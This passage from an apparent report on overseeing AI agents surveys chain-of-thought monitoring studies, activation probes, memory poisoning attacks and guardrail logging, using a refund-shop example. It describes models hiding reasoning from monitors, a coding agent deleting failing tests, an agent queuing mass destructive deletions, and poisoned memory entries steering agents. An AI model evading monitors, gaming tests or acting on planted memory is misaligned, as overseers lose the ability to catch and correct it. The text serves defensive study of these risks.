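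They use only difficult questions, which should require reasoning, and only correct answers, because a confused model may write confused text for reasons unrelated to transparency. They don't penalize wrong turns as long as the key steps are there.

Emmons and colleagues checked the grader by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language reduced legibility to between 0 and 50%. Removing paragraphs or important steps reduced coverage, though the remaining text often stayed legible. They then scored five models on science, mathematics and puzzle benchmarks, using the raw reasoning instead of the summaries that users see.

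| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores ease the worry that models might drift into private codes or stop writing down their steps, but they are weak evidence about motives. A model that took its answer from a hint and then wrote out a complete independent proof could score 100% on both scales. Emmons and colleagues describe the measure, which excludes faithfulness, as an early warning for ordinary conditions, not a test of models that try to deceive. The benchmarks also consist of questions with known answers, so the scores may not apply to an agent that spends an hour changing a company's files.

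### What reasoning adds to actions

The direct way to test the case for the chain of thought is to give the same monitor different records and compare its verdicts. OpenAI has done this in two steps. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) argued for judging reasoning by whether a monitor can use it to detect misbehaviour, and no longer by its faithfulness. Guan and colleagues then built a suite of evaluations around that idea. In each one, a model performs a task and a second model answers a question about what it did. The monitor sees either the chain of thought, or the actions and final output, or everything. The suite has three kinds of test:

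- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome test concerns a property of the result that the researchers can check, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

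The suite summarizes results in a number called g-mean², which combines the two error rates of a monitor. In its basic form,

g-mean² = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. In the shop's table, a threshold of 50 scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, 80 scores 0.69 and 95 scores 0.40. The lowest threshold scores highest even though 99 of its 108 alerts are false, because the measure doesn't account for how rare improper refunds are. The measure is better for comparing monitors than for making staffing decisions.

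According to the Astra system card, Guan and colleagues found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's tests of Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, showed the same pattern.

Such results need careful statistics because, in an intervention test, a hint may appear to change an answer by chance. The monitor then loses points for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues found that this had caused an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint had an effect and the remaining 40% to score the monitor. With that correction, the results from late in that run were too unreliable to report.

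In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (October 2026) give a more detailed comparison on small open models that run the same layers several times for each token. More passes let a model do more computation without writing it down, so the researchers tested whether it would also reveal less.

They used 865 questions in eight tasks, each with and without a cue. In five tasks the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three it was an extra condition that the model should take into account. If Y = 1 means that the model's answer passed a check, X = 1 that the cue was present and Z = 1 that the monitor attributed the answer to the cue, then the share of successes due to the cue is at least

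R = (P(Y=1 | X=1) − P(Y=1 | X=0)) / P(Y=1 | X=1)

and the monitorability score is

min(P(Z=1 | X=1, Y=1) / R, 1)

If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts with the cue and 25% without it, R is (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or two thirds. If the monitor attributes half of the successful answers to the cue, the score is 0.5/0.667, or 75%. The average scores below are for models running their normal number of passes, with no instruction to hide anything.

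| What the monitor reads | Ouro 1.4B | Ouro 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.0% | 35.9% |
| Chain of thought only | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| Both | 73.5% | 74.7% |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. For the larger model, the score on logic puzzles was 1% from the final answer alone, because a correct solution looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it. Reading the chain of thought raised that score to 73%. On legal judgments, the final answer alone already gave a score of 96%.

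The design probably overstates the benefit of reading the chain of thought, for two reasons. The models had no tools, so the "action" was only a written answer, which contains far less evidence than a trace of commands and payments. The score also ignores false alarms, so a monitor that blamed the cue every time would get 100%. OpenAI's tests avoid both problems, and monitors still do better with access to the reasoning. But OpenAI adds that a monitor can usually catch highly destructive actions from the actions alone, so the reasoning helps most with subtle misconduct.

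### When the reasoning omits the reason

The most common objection is that a chain of thought can leave out what drove the answer, and the looped-model study contains evidence for this. On the safety questions, a monitor reading the chain of thought scored only 38% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one, although nobody had asked the models to conceal the user's guess. For most of the answers that depended on the guess, the monitor could not recognize any sign of its influence in the reasoning.

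*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) replies that monitoring doesn't need complete faithfulness. It considers a monitor that stops a model as soon as the model reasons about a specific dangerous capability. Irrelevant text and hidden reasoning about harmless tasks don't undermine such a monitor. It fails only if the dangerous reasoning is missing from the text or encoded. This view relies mainly on the argument from difficulty, which holds that a hard enough dangerous task will force the model to write out the relevant steps.

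*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that last step. It distinguishes how necessary the reasoning is for a task from what the monitor is trying to find out. The refund agent illustrates the difference. To settle a complicated claim with four orders and two partial refunds, the agent may have to write out its arithmetic, but it doesn't have to write that it is being generous to avoid a bad rating.

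Despite this objection, a sentence in the chain of thought that admits a bad reason is strong evidence of misconduct and easy to find. A chain of thought with no such admission is weaker evidence that the agent behaved well, and how weak depends on whether the misconduct would have required written reasoning. Most models would probably need written reasoning to plan a break-in across several machines, but not to be lenient with one customer.

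### Why OpenAI keeps graders away from the reasoning

Training a model against bad reasoning may remove the evidence of misconduct without stopping the misconduct. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores the attempts, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader reads "this test keeps failing, so I'll remove it" in a coding agent's reasoning and gives a low score. The agent can then earn a higher score by leaving the test alone, or by deleting it without writing the sentence. Training rewards both changes, but after the second, the agent still deletes the test and a monitor can no longer find the plan in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues name this danger in the title of their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

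Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong optimization pressure directly on chains of thought. The grader can score the result and the actions, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and alerts people. Keeping the two separate matters more than which type of model is used, because if the monitor's alerts affect the scores, the monitor is grading the reasoning.

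OpenAI accidentally let graders read the chain of thought during some of the training of its recent models. It published an analysis with evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed in an outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. This is some reassurance about small accidents, but it doesn't show that heavy or deliberate training pressure on the chain of thought would be safe.

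Training pressure can also affect the chain of thought indirectly, even if no grader reads it. A developer who penalizes long answers to save money may get shorter reasoning, and Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang cite work by Little (2026) on how such penalties reduce monitorability.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The most serious evidence against relying on the chain of thought comes from OpenAI's own tests of Astra. Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of text. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains, but it remained on a few tasks. In one set of health questions, an added opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave justifications that seemed independent of that opinion.

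A monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but OpenAI attributes other gains to quirks of the tests. A monitor that read everything generally did worse on Astra, so the clearer actions didn't make up for the thinner reasoning.

Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI had previously treated the lack of this ability as good news, in an article called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that can't control how it reasons in text would presumably also struggle to hide something there. The test gives a model a problem along with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models complied at these rates:

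| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide misconduct, Astra sometimes evaded monitors, mainly those that read only the chain of thought. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required.

The argument from difficulty therefore still holds, but for fewer tasks than before. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. Expressed as a length of time, the difficulty was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra may now be able to work out, without writing anything, a plan that Sol would have had to write down.

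OpenAI observed that Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, but doesn't know the cause. It is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning. If that is right, avoiding such grading is not enough to preserve the reasoning. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes in the model's architecture weren't the cause. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, questions this and suggests that the cause may be recurrent depth, a technique similar to the loops that Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested.

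Their results partly support each side. When the smaller Ouro model was told to conceal the cue, going from four passes to eight cut its score from 78% to 42% on logic, from 41% to 24% on science and from 54% to 44% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline, and without the instruction the average across all eight fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.8%. Another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, averaged 81% in ordinary conditions, while six non-looped models of similar size or depth averaged between 66% and 77%. Loops can evidently reduce monitorability in some conditions, but results from models with a few billion parameters can't establish what happened in Astra.

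Another LessWrong commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer do the job developers now give it. OpenAI is less pessimistic. It stresses that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests. It says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unpublished limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

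### Reading activations at the moment of a tool call

One such method uses the model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes while processing its context, instead of its text. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one fact from the activations, such as whether the next step needs a tool. A probe can work even when the model writes no reasoning.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested probes at the point where an agent either answers or calls a tool. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each decision and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into simpler features, some of which people can label. One probe then estimated whether the step required a tool. Another rated the risk of the next call as low, medium or high. Reading data counts as low risk, while sending messages or logging in counts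 as high.

| Result on held-out data | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whether a tool was needed | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Needed tools the probe missed | 26% | 25% |
| False alarms when no tool was needed | 23% | 32% |
| Accuracy on the risk of the call | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| High-risk calls rated as high | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The risk accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most calls were low-risk. A probe that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7% for Gemma. Detection of high-risk calls is a more useful measure, and the probes flagged about 70% of these calls before they ran. In a replay of 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. An omission leaves no tool call to inspect, so a monitor that checks only actions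 could easily miss it.

Without retraining, the tool-need probe matched the correct label on a different benchmark 88% of the time for GPT-OSS and 78% for Gemma. The risk probe transferred less well, and Tatsat and Shater conclude that users would have to recalibrate the thresholds for new tools. They found that simpler probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the original data, but they prefer the autoencoder because an auditor can see which features led to a warning, such as those for passwords and logins.

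Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, trained a probe to detect when an agent repeats itself, drifts off its task or gets stuck. Its best version reached an AUROC of 0.84, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen bad step above a randomly chosen good one 84% of the time. The probe added no measurable delay, whereas a second model that read the agent's text added about 11%. But they had only 35 training examples, with approximate labels, and they picked the best of several layers, which tends to inflate the result. They call the work a feasibility study.

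Neither study tested whether a probe can detect a bad motive. A high-risk rating on a payment would give the refund shop a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was honest about the scratch. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so a company that rents its model through an ordinary text interface depends on the provider to run them.

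## The case for tracking what is written to memory

Tool-call traces, reasoning monitors and probes usually cover one run at a time, so they can miss a mistake that passes from one run to another, as the false approval in note 58 did. Engineers who prioritize tracking memory argue that a company can explain such a payment only if it recorded who wrote the note and on what basis.

Memory also makes an attacker's job easier. Without it, someone who hides instructions in a web page normally has to get the agent to read that page each time. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a single successful write to memory is enough, because the agent later retrieves the entry as trusted knowledge. One false note can then affect every customer whose request leads the agent to retrieve it.

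### Kinds of memory and the life of an entry

| Kind | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | All the text the model can read at one step | Until the run ends or the text drops out |
| Summary | A shorter version of earlier text, written by a model | The rest of the run, or longer if the software saves it |
| Files | Notes and instructions in ordinary documents | Until someone changes or deletes them |
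| Vector store | Short entries that software searches by meaning | Until someone changes or deletes them |
| Shared store | Entries that several agents can read and write | Until someone changes or deletes them |

A vector store converts each entry into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the agent's query the same way and returns the entries with the closest numbers, which may share no words with the query.

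Dash and colleagues also sort long-term memory by content into facts, records of past tasks, and step-by-step procedures. They consider procedures the most dangerous to corrupt, because a procedure directly controls what the agent does next.

A memory entry can be written in four ways. The agent may read an instruction to remember something, or it may follow a standing policy to save whatever seems useful. Software may summarize the history when the context fills up or a session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what the entry contains.

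Products also differ in how they retrieve memory. The agent OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool, whereas HERMES copies its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. Later, the agent or a separate program may revise an entry or merge it with others. Someone may eventually delete the entry, which also removes the evidence of what the agent had stored. *MemLineage*, a system by Ouyang and Hou (2026), therefore keeps the record of the original entry and adds a marker with the reason for the deletion.

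### What a memory log should contain

A useful log needs at least six fields. The right-hand column describes note 71, a new entry in the refund shop's store.

| Field | Question | Note 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Which person or program wrote the entry? | Refund agent |
| Source | What was it based on? | Message 2207, from a customer |
| Time | When did this happen, and in which run? | Day 1, 10:14, run 118 |
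| Trust level | How reliable is the source? | External |
| Previous version | Which entries did it replace or combine? | None |
| Later reads | Which runs retrieved it, and for what query? | None yet |

A note's author is easy to confuse with the source of its information. The shop's own agent wrote note 71, so a digital signature would correctly show that the note came from a trusted program, even though the information in it came from a stranger.

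The shop's software should fill in the source, because neither the model nor the message is a reliable guide to it. A customer could write "Source: store manager". Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They add that a company has to keep the original text for as long as any memory depends on it. A hash of message 2207 isn't enough, because nobody can recover the message from it.

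*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, finds that every memory system it covers at least partly supports writing and retrieval. None fully supports handling conflicting entries or checking an entry against its evidence.

### From day 1 to day 9

Suppose the shop requires a photo for every damage claim.

- **Day 1.** A customer asks where her kettle is. She adds that the shop no longer needs photos for damage claims under 200 dollars. The agent finds the parcel, answers her and saves the claim as note 71.
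- **Day 5.** A nightly program asks a model to tidy the refund notes. It merges note 71 with notes 12 and 33, both written by a manager, into note 80, a short list of refund rules.
- **Day 9.** Another customer reports a broken 150-dollar coffee grinder and sends no photo. The agent reads note 80, looks up the order and pays.

The day 1 trace contains the false rule but no harm. It shows a parcel look-up, a saved note and a polite reply, so a reviewer would have no reason to pick it out. The day 9 trace contains the payment, but by then the false rule appears as shop policy, and the agent's reasoning ("the rules say no photo under 200 dollars") is correct given what it read. The day 5 merge may not appear in any agent's trace, since the nightly program isn't part of a run.

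The memory log connects the three days:

| Day | Operation | Entry | By | Based on | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write | 71 | Refund agent, run 118 | Message 2207 | External |
| 5 | Merge | 80 | Nightly program | Notes 12, 33 and 71 | External, because of note 71 |
| 9 | Read | 80 | Refund agent, run 964 | Query "damage claim, photo" | External |

An investigator who questions the payment can trace it back from run 964 to note 80, then to note 71 and message 2207. She can also search forward for other runs that read note 80. If 23 runs have read it and 8 of them paid for damage without a photo, she needs to check only those 8 refunds instead of all the refunds that month.

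This chain shows that note 80 was in the agent's context before it paid, but not that the note caused the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* stresses that no log, however detailed, can show what the agent would have done without the note. To find out, someone has to rerun the task with and without it. If the agent pays in 18 of 20 reruns with note 80 and in 1 of 20 without it, the note almost certainly caused the payment. The survey therefore advises spending money on the ability to replay runs before spending it on more detailed logs.

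The trust level on day 5 also requires a decision. In MemLineage, levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). Each link from a parent entry p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the new entry. The new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Suppose notes 12 and 33 have level 0, note 71 has level 3 and τ is 0.3. If note 71 gets a weight of 0.6, which is above τ, note 80 gets level 3 and the shop can refuse to make payments based on that note. If note 71 gets a weight of 0.2, which is below τ, note 80 gets level 0 and the agent treats a customer's claim as a trusted rule.

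Repeated rewriting makes this failure more likely. In one test, Ouyang and Hou start with a weight of 0.9 and reduce it by 30% at each step. By the fifth link it is 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would catch the first link but miss the fifth. A lower threshold helps, but then one customer's remark can make a whole summary untrusted, and a refund agent gets most of its information from customers. Shah and Kathrotia suggest tracking the source of each claim, or summarizing trusted and untrusted text separately.

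### How often poisoning works

A memory poisoning attack causes an agent to store something false or harmful that affects its later behaviour. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of such an attack on six models. They planted text in otherwise ordinary documents, such as news articles, code and legal filings, and combined the documents with a total of 700 false memories. Some of these concerned the user's beliefs or preferences, and others how the agent should use its tools. The attacker had no access to the memory store or the later conversation. The ranges below are across models.

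| Stage | Beliefs and preferences | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself stored the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| A separate memory program stored it | 14–86% | 5.5–83% |
| The system retrieved it for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The agent acted on it, once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All stages together, related request | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| All stages together, unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

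Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest figure in every storage range. It stored only 6.5% of the false memories about tool use, while the other five models stored at least 67%. But when it did retrieve one for a related request, it acted on it 60% of the time. Not storing false memories therefore protected it much more than resisting them after retrieval. The last row shows that the danger is limited, because a planted memory about file uploads rarely affects an unrelated request, such as one about dinner. This wouldn't protect the refund agent much, because nearly all its requests are about refunds.

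The agent's design matters as well as the model. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and HERMES on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in 3,240 test cases. OpenClaw stored the harmful entry in 34% of cases on average and HERMES in 67%. Of the stored entries, 17% influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives overall success rates of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely, and it reads its whole memory in every session. The gap in storage rates was widest for false claims that looked like ordinary facts, such as note 71. OpenClaw stored 8% of them and HERMES 65%.

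*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memory shifted their behaviour towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. Entries that arrived through other agents or tool results did more damage than those from user input, which is a reason to log each entry's source as well as its text.

Earlier work deserves more caution. One well-known attack had reported success rates above 95% for storage and above 70% for the final effect on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that it was tested largely in idealized settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that many attacks assume direct access to the memory store or the agent. Another attack requires the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. Pulipaka and colleagues and Dash and colleagues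 avoid these assumptions, but in many of Dash's cases the planted text came in a labelled block instead of through a real tool call.

### How well defences work

Companies already use detectors for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads). Dash and colleagues tested four of them on memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with explicit signals, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like normal content. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. A detector can't determine from the text "no photo needed under 200 dollars" whether the shop has such a rule.

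Better instructions to the model can work well until the attacker adapts. Pulipaka and colleagues improved the instructions automatically, and the share of false beliefs and preferences stored fell to 6% or less on all six models. When they adapted the attack to the new instructions, the rate for Kimi-K2.6 rose from 6% to 65%, but three other models stayed below 3%.

MemLineage instead lets the agent store and read the doubtful entry but stops it from using that entry to justify a sensitive action. In one scenario, an agent summarizes an outside document in its first session and reads only the summary in its second, much like days 1 and 9. When the system checked only signatures, the agent sent a harmful email, because its own software had properly signed the summary. The system blocked the email when it also checked the summary's lineage.

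Most of these tests were scripted, so they show that the mechanism works as designed when the links are right. The tests with live models were small. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the harmful action went ahead in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. By the paper's calculation, a result of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

### When nobody attacks

Memory also goes wrong through ordinary use. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the gradual loss of detail when a model summarizes its own summaries. An agent that handles 50 interactions a day has 350 after a week, and by then its software may have compressed the earliest ones at least three times. Unusual details tend to go first, and rare cases depend on them. Repeated summaries can also exaggerate a user's preference more with each pass, as *Governing Evolving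 Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates. In the shop, "prefers email" could become "never phone this customer".

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave the model the correct solutions and had it write general lessons. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 53% after ten rounds when it updated its lessons after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

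Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own memory over 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, all four models lost at least 10 points from their peak. Claude Sonnet 5 still ended 8 points above its level without memory, which contradicts their statement that every model ended at or below that level.

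Shah and Kathrotia cite two results that bear directly on day 5. In the first, 48 of 49 combinations of a memory system and a model kept a claim but lost the limits on its authority when they merged entries. Labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the unauthorized actions that had followed. In the second, programs that shortened an agent's context kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints, and pinning the constraints separately preserved most of them.

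Facts change, so keeping every old entry isn't enough. Memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory at all once earlier facts had reversed. A better arrangement keeps the original observations unchanged as evidence and marks outdated ones as revoked. Reviewers can then compare an entry such as "never phone this customer" with the message it came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that the least work has been done on preserving this provenance when a model condenses many entries into one.

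### Are memory operations just tool calls?

Engineers who already log every tool call may see no need for a memory layer. Saving note 71 was a tool call, so a complete log already contains its text, and an investigator can search for the sentence about photos. A separate layer would mean more software to maintain and a second copy of customers' data. Research on agent logs gives these engineers some support, since Wang, Sun and colleagues compare logging systems on ten criteria, none of them specific to memory.

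The memory log can sit in the same database as the tool calls and use the same format, but it needs some fields that an ordinary tool-call log lacks. A call to save a note contains the text, but usually not the message it came from. Trace identifiers connect the steps of one run, so they don't cover the path from day 1 to day 9, which crosses two runs and a nightly program. Searching for the note's text also fails once a model has rephrased it.

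Many memory operations aren't tool calls. In one of the two arrangements that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, a separate program reads the conversation and decides what to save, so the agent never requests a write. HERMES also reads its memory without requesting anything. Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 240 multi-step runs and report that they could detect violations from records of information moving between stores that they couldn't detect from tool-only logs. They built both the system and the faults, so an independent test would be more convincing.

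Both kinds of log miss some memory. When software summarizes the context mid-run to shorten it, the agent makes no tool call, and the summary may never reach the memory store. The customer's instruction not to phone her can then disappear with no log entry to show when. The software has to record each summary with a pointer to the full text it replaced.

The server that runs the model has an even less visible store. To save time, the server keeps the intermediate numbers it has already computed for a conversation. These numbers may remain after the agent abandons an attempt and its software deletes the text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of open models in which the leftover numbers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Clearing the numbers fixed every case.

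Other stores go untracked because nobody thought of them as memory. The refund agent might write "manager approved" in an order's comment field, where another agent will read it during a routine look-up the next week. A coding agent can leave instructions for later runs in a code comment, and the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack improvised a message board to share information. Researchers also define memory differently. Dash and colleagues include saved procedures, while *Externalization in LLM Agents* puts them in a separate category, skills.

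A tool-call log would contain both the comment and the later look-up, but nothing would connect them. The shop could treat as memory every place where an agent can write and later read, and record a source for each entry. A recorder in the kernel could help find such places among the files on the agent's machine. Someone has to go through the agent's permissions to list the comment fields in outside systems.

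## The case for guardrails and a log of their decisions

A memory log can show why the refund agent approved a 150-dollar claim for a coffee grinder without requiring a photo, but it can't get the money back. People who put guardrails first would rather work on a check that stops the payment. If the payment tool blocks every damage claim without a photo, the agent can't pay one, regardless of what it remembers or how it reasons.

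The argument for guardrails is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software in a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A permission check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas even a perfect trace of the session could only have explained the loss afterward.

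A guardrail's decision is also a useful signal, because it marks the step where something may have gone wrong. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. The automatic reviewer denied 7 of them, few enough for a person to read in a few minutes. Decisions also help explain alerts from other sources. When OpenAI's security team receives a warning that Codex did something unusual on an employee's machine, an AI assistant looks up the original request, the approval decisions and any network blocks, and staff then judge whether the agent made an honest mistake (OpenAI, 2026).

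### From the incoming text to the reply

An agent can meet five kinds of guardrail, in this order:

1. An input classifier checks text that is about to enter the agent's context. In the shop, it could flag an email that tells the agent to ignore the refund rules.
2. A permission rule compares the requested tool and its arguments with a fixed list. OpenAI lets Codex contact expected web addresses, blocks pastebin.com and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.
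3. An action classifier, usually a language model, judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it.
4. Human approval pauses the run until a person says yes or no.
5. An output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. It could remove another customer's address from the refund agent's reply.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that combines several of these and replaces most human approvals with a classifier. A probe scans files, web pages and tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any. Permission rules allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. Shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first, a model outputs a single token, "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking. If it outputs "block", the model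 examines the same input again and reasons before it decides.

The second stage trades some safety for convenience. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that its justifications can't influence the decision, and removes tool results because they can contain hidden instructions. The classifier can therefore work even if the agent's chain of thought is empty or misleading. When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software refers the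 matter to a person.

### What a decision record should contain

Suppose the refund shop had an action classifier on day 9, when the agent paid for the grinder. A full record of its decision might look like this:

| Field | Question | Grinder refund |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What did the guardrail check? | Payment of 150 dollars, run 964 |
| Rule and version | Which check ran, in which version? | Refund classifier, version 12 |
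| Score | How suspicious was the action? | 0.55 |
| Threshold | At what score does it block? | 0.60 |
| Decision | Did it allow, block or escalate? | Allow |
| Override | Did a person reverse the decision? | No |

The classifier let this payment through, so a log that recorded only triggers would contain none of these fields. Because the pass was logged, an investigator can see that the classifier came close to stopping the payment.

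Several companies already offer formats for recording guardrail decisions, but OpenTelemetry's list of operations from spring 2026 doesn't include one. Microsoft gives each guardrail check its own span under the model call or tool call it protects. The span can record the guardrail's name, the decision and its reason, and the category, severity and score of each risk found. NVIDIA also creates a span for each check and marks it when the check blocks a request. AWS's *GuardrailTrace* has an action field that is either "INTERVENED" or "NONE".

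The log needs a field for overrides because if staff repeatedly reverse the same kind of block, the rule probably raises false alarms. It also helps to record who or what allowed an action and for how long. Anthropic's log format for Claude Code distinguishes decisions by configuration, by a hook and by a user. It also separates a user's temporary permission from a permanent one, after which nobody will be asked about the next such command.

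### Why the passes matter

Suppose the shop's input classifier checks 4,000 texts a week and flags 200, and staff find that 160 of those are attacks and 40 are false alarms. Then 80% of its alerts are correct, but the miss rate is still unknown because any missed attacks are among the 3,800 texts that passed. The classifier missed 6% of attacks if 10 got through (10 of 170), but 75% if 480 did (480 of 640). The log of triggers is identical in both cases. It also can't be used to calculate the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that were flagged, because it doesn't show how many texts were harmless.

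With the passes on record, staff can estimate the miss rate from a sample. Suppose they read a random tenth of the passes, 380 texts, and find 4 attacks. That suggests about 40 missed attacks in all, and a miss rate of 40/200, or 20%. Because the sample contains only 4 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 38%. Staff can also test the classifier on attacks they wrote themselves, which gives a firmer figure, but only for attacks of that kind.

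Companies can log what a new rule flags before they trust it to block anything. Amazon's guardrails have a "Detect" mode that records a finding and lets the text through. In an example from Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, the filter flagged a message as an insult with high confidence, logged the action "NONE" and let the model answer. A company can review a week of such records to see how much harmless work the rule would have interrupted.

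### When weekly triggers fall from 200 to 50

Suppose the shop's classifier flags 200 texts one week and 50 the next. The drop has at least four possible explanations, and in three of them the shop is less protected than before, even though a manager might take the drop as good news.

| Explanation | Texts checked | Scores of 0.60 or more | Threshold | Evidence in another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
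| Ordinary week, for comparison | 4,000 | 200 | 0.60 | |
| Fewer attacks | 4,000 | 50 | 0.60 | Memory: fewer new notes in which customers state refund rules |
| Changed wording | 4,000 | 50 | 0.60 | Chain of thought: the agent still cites customers' claims as rules |
| Check disabled for email | 1,000 | 50 | 0.60 | Performance: the time spent on the check disappears from most runs |
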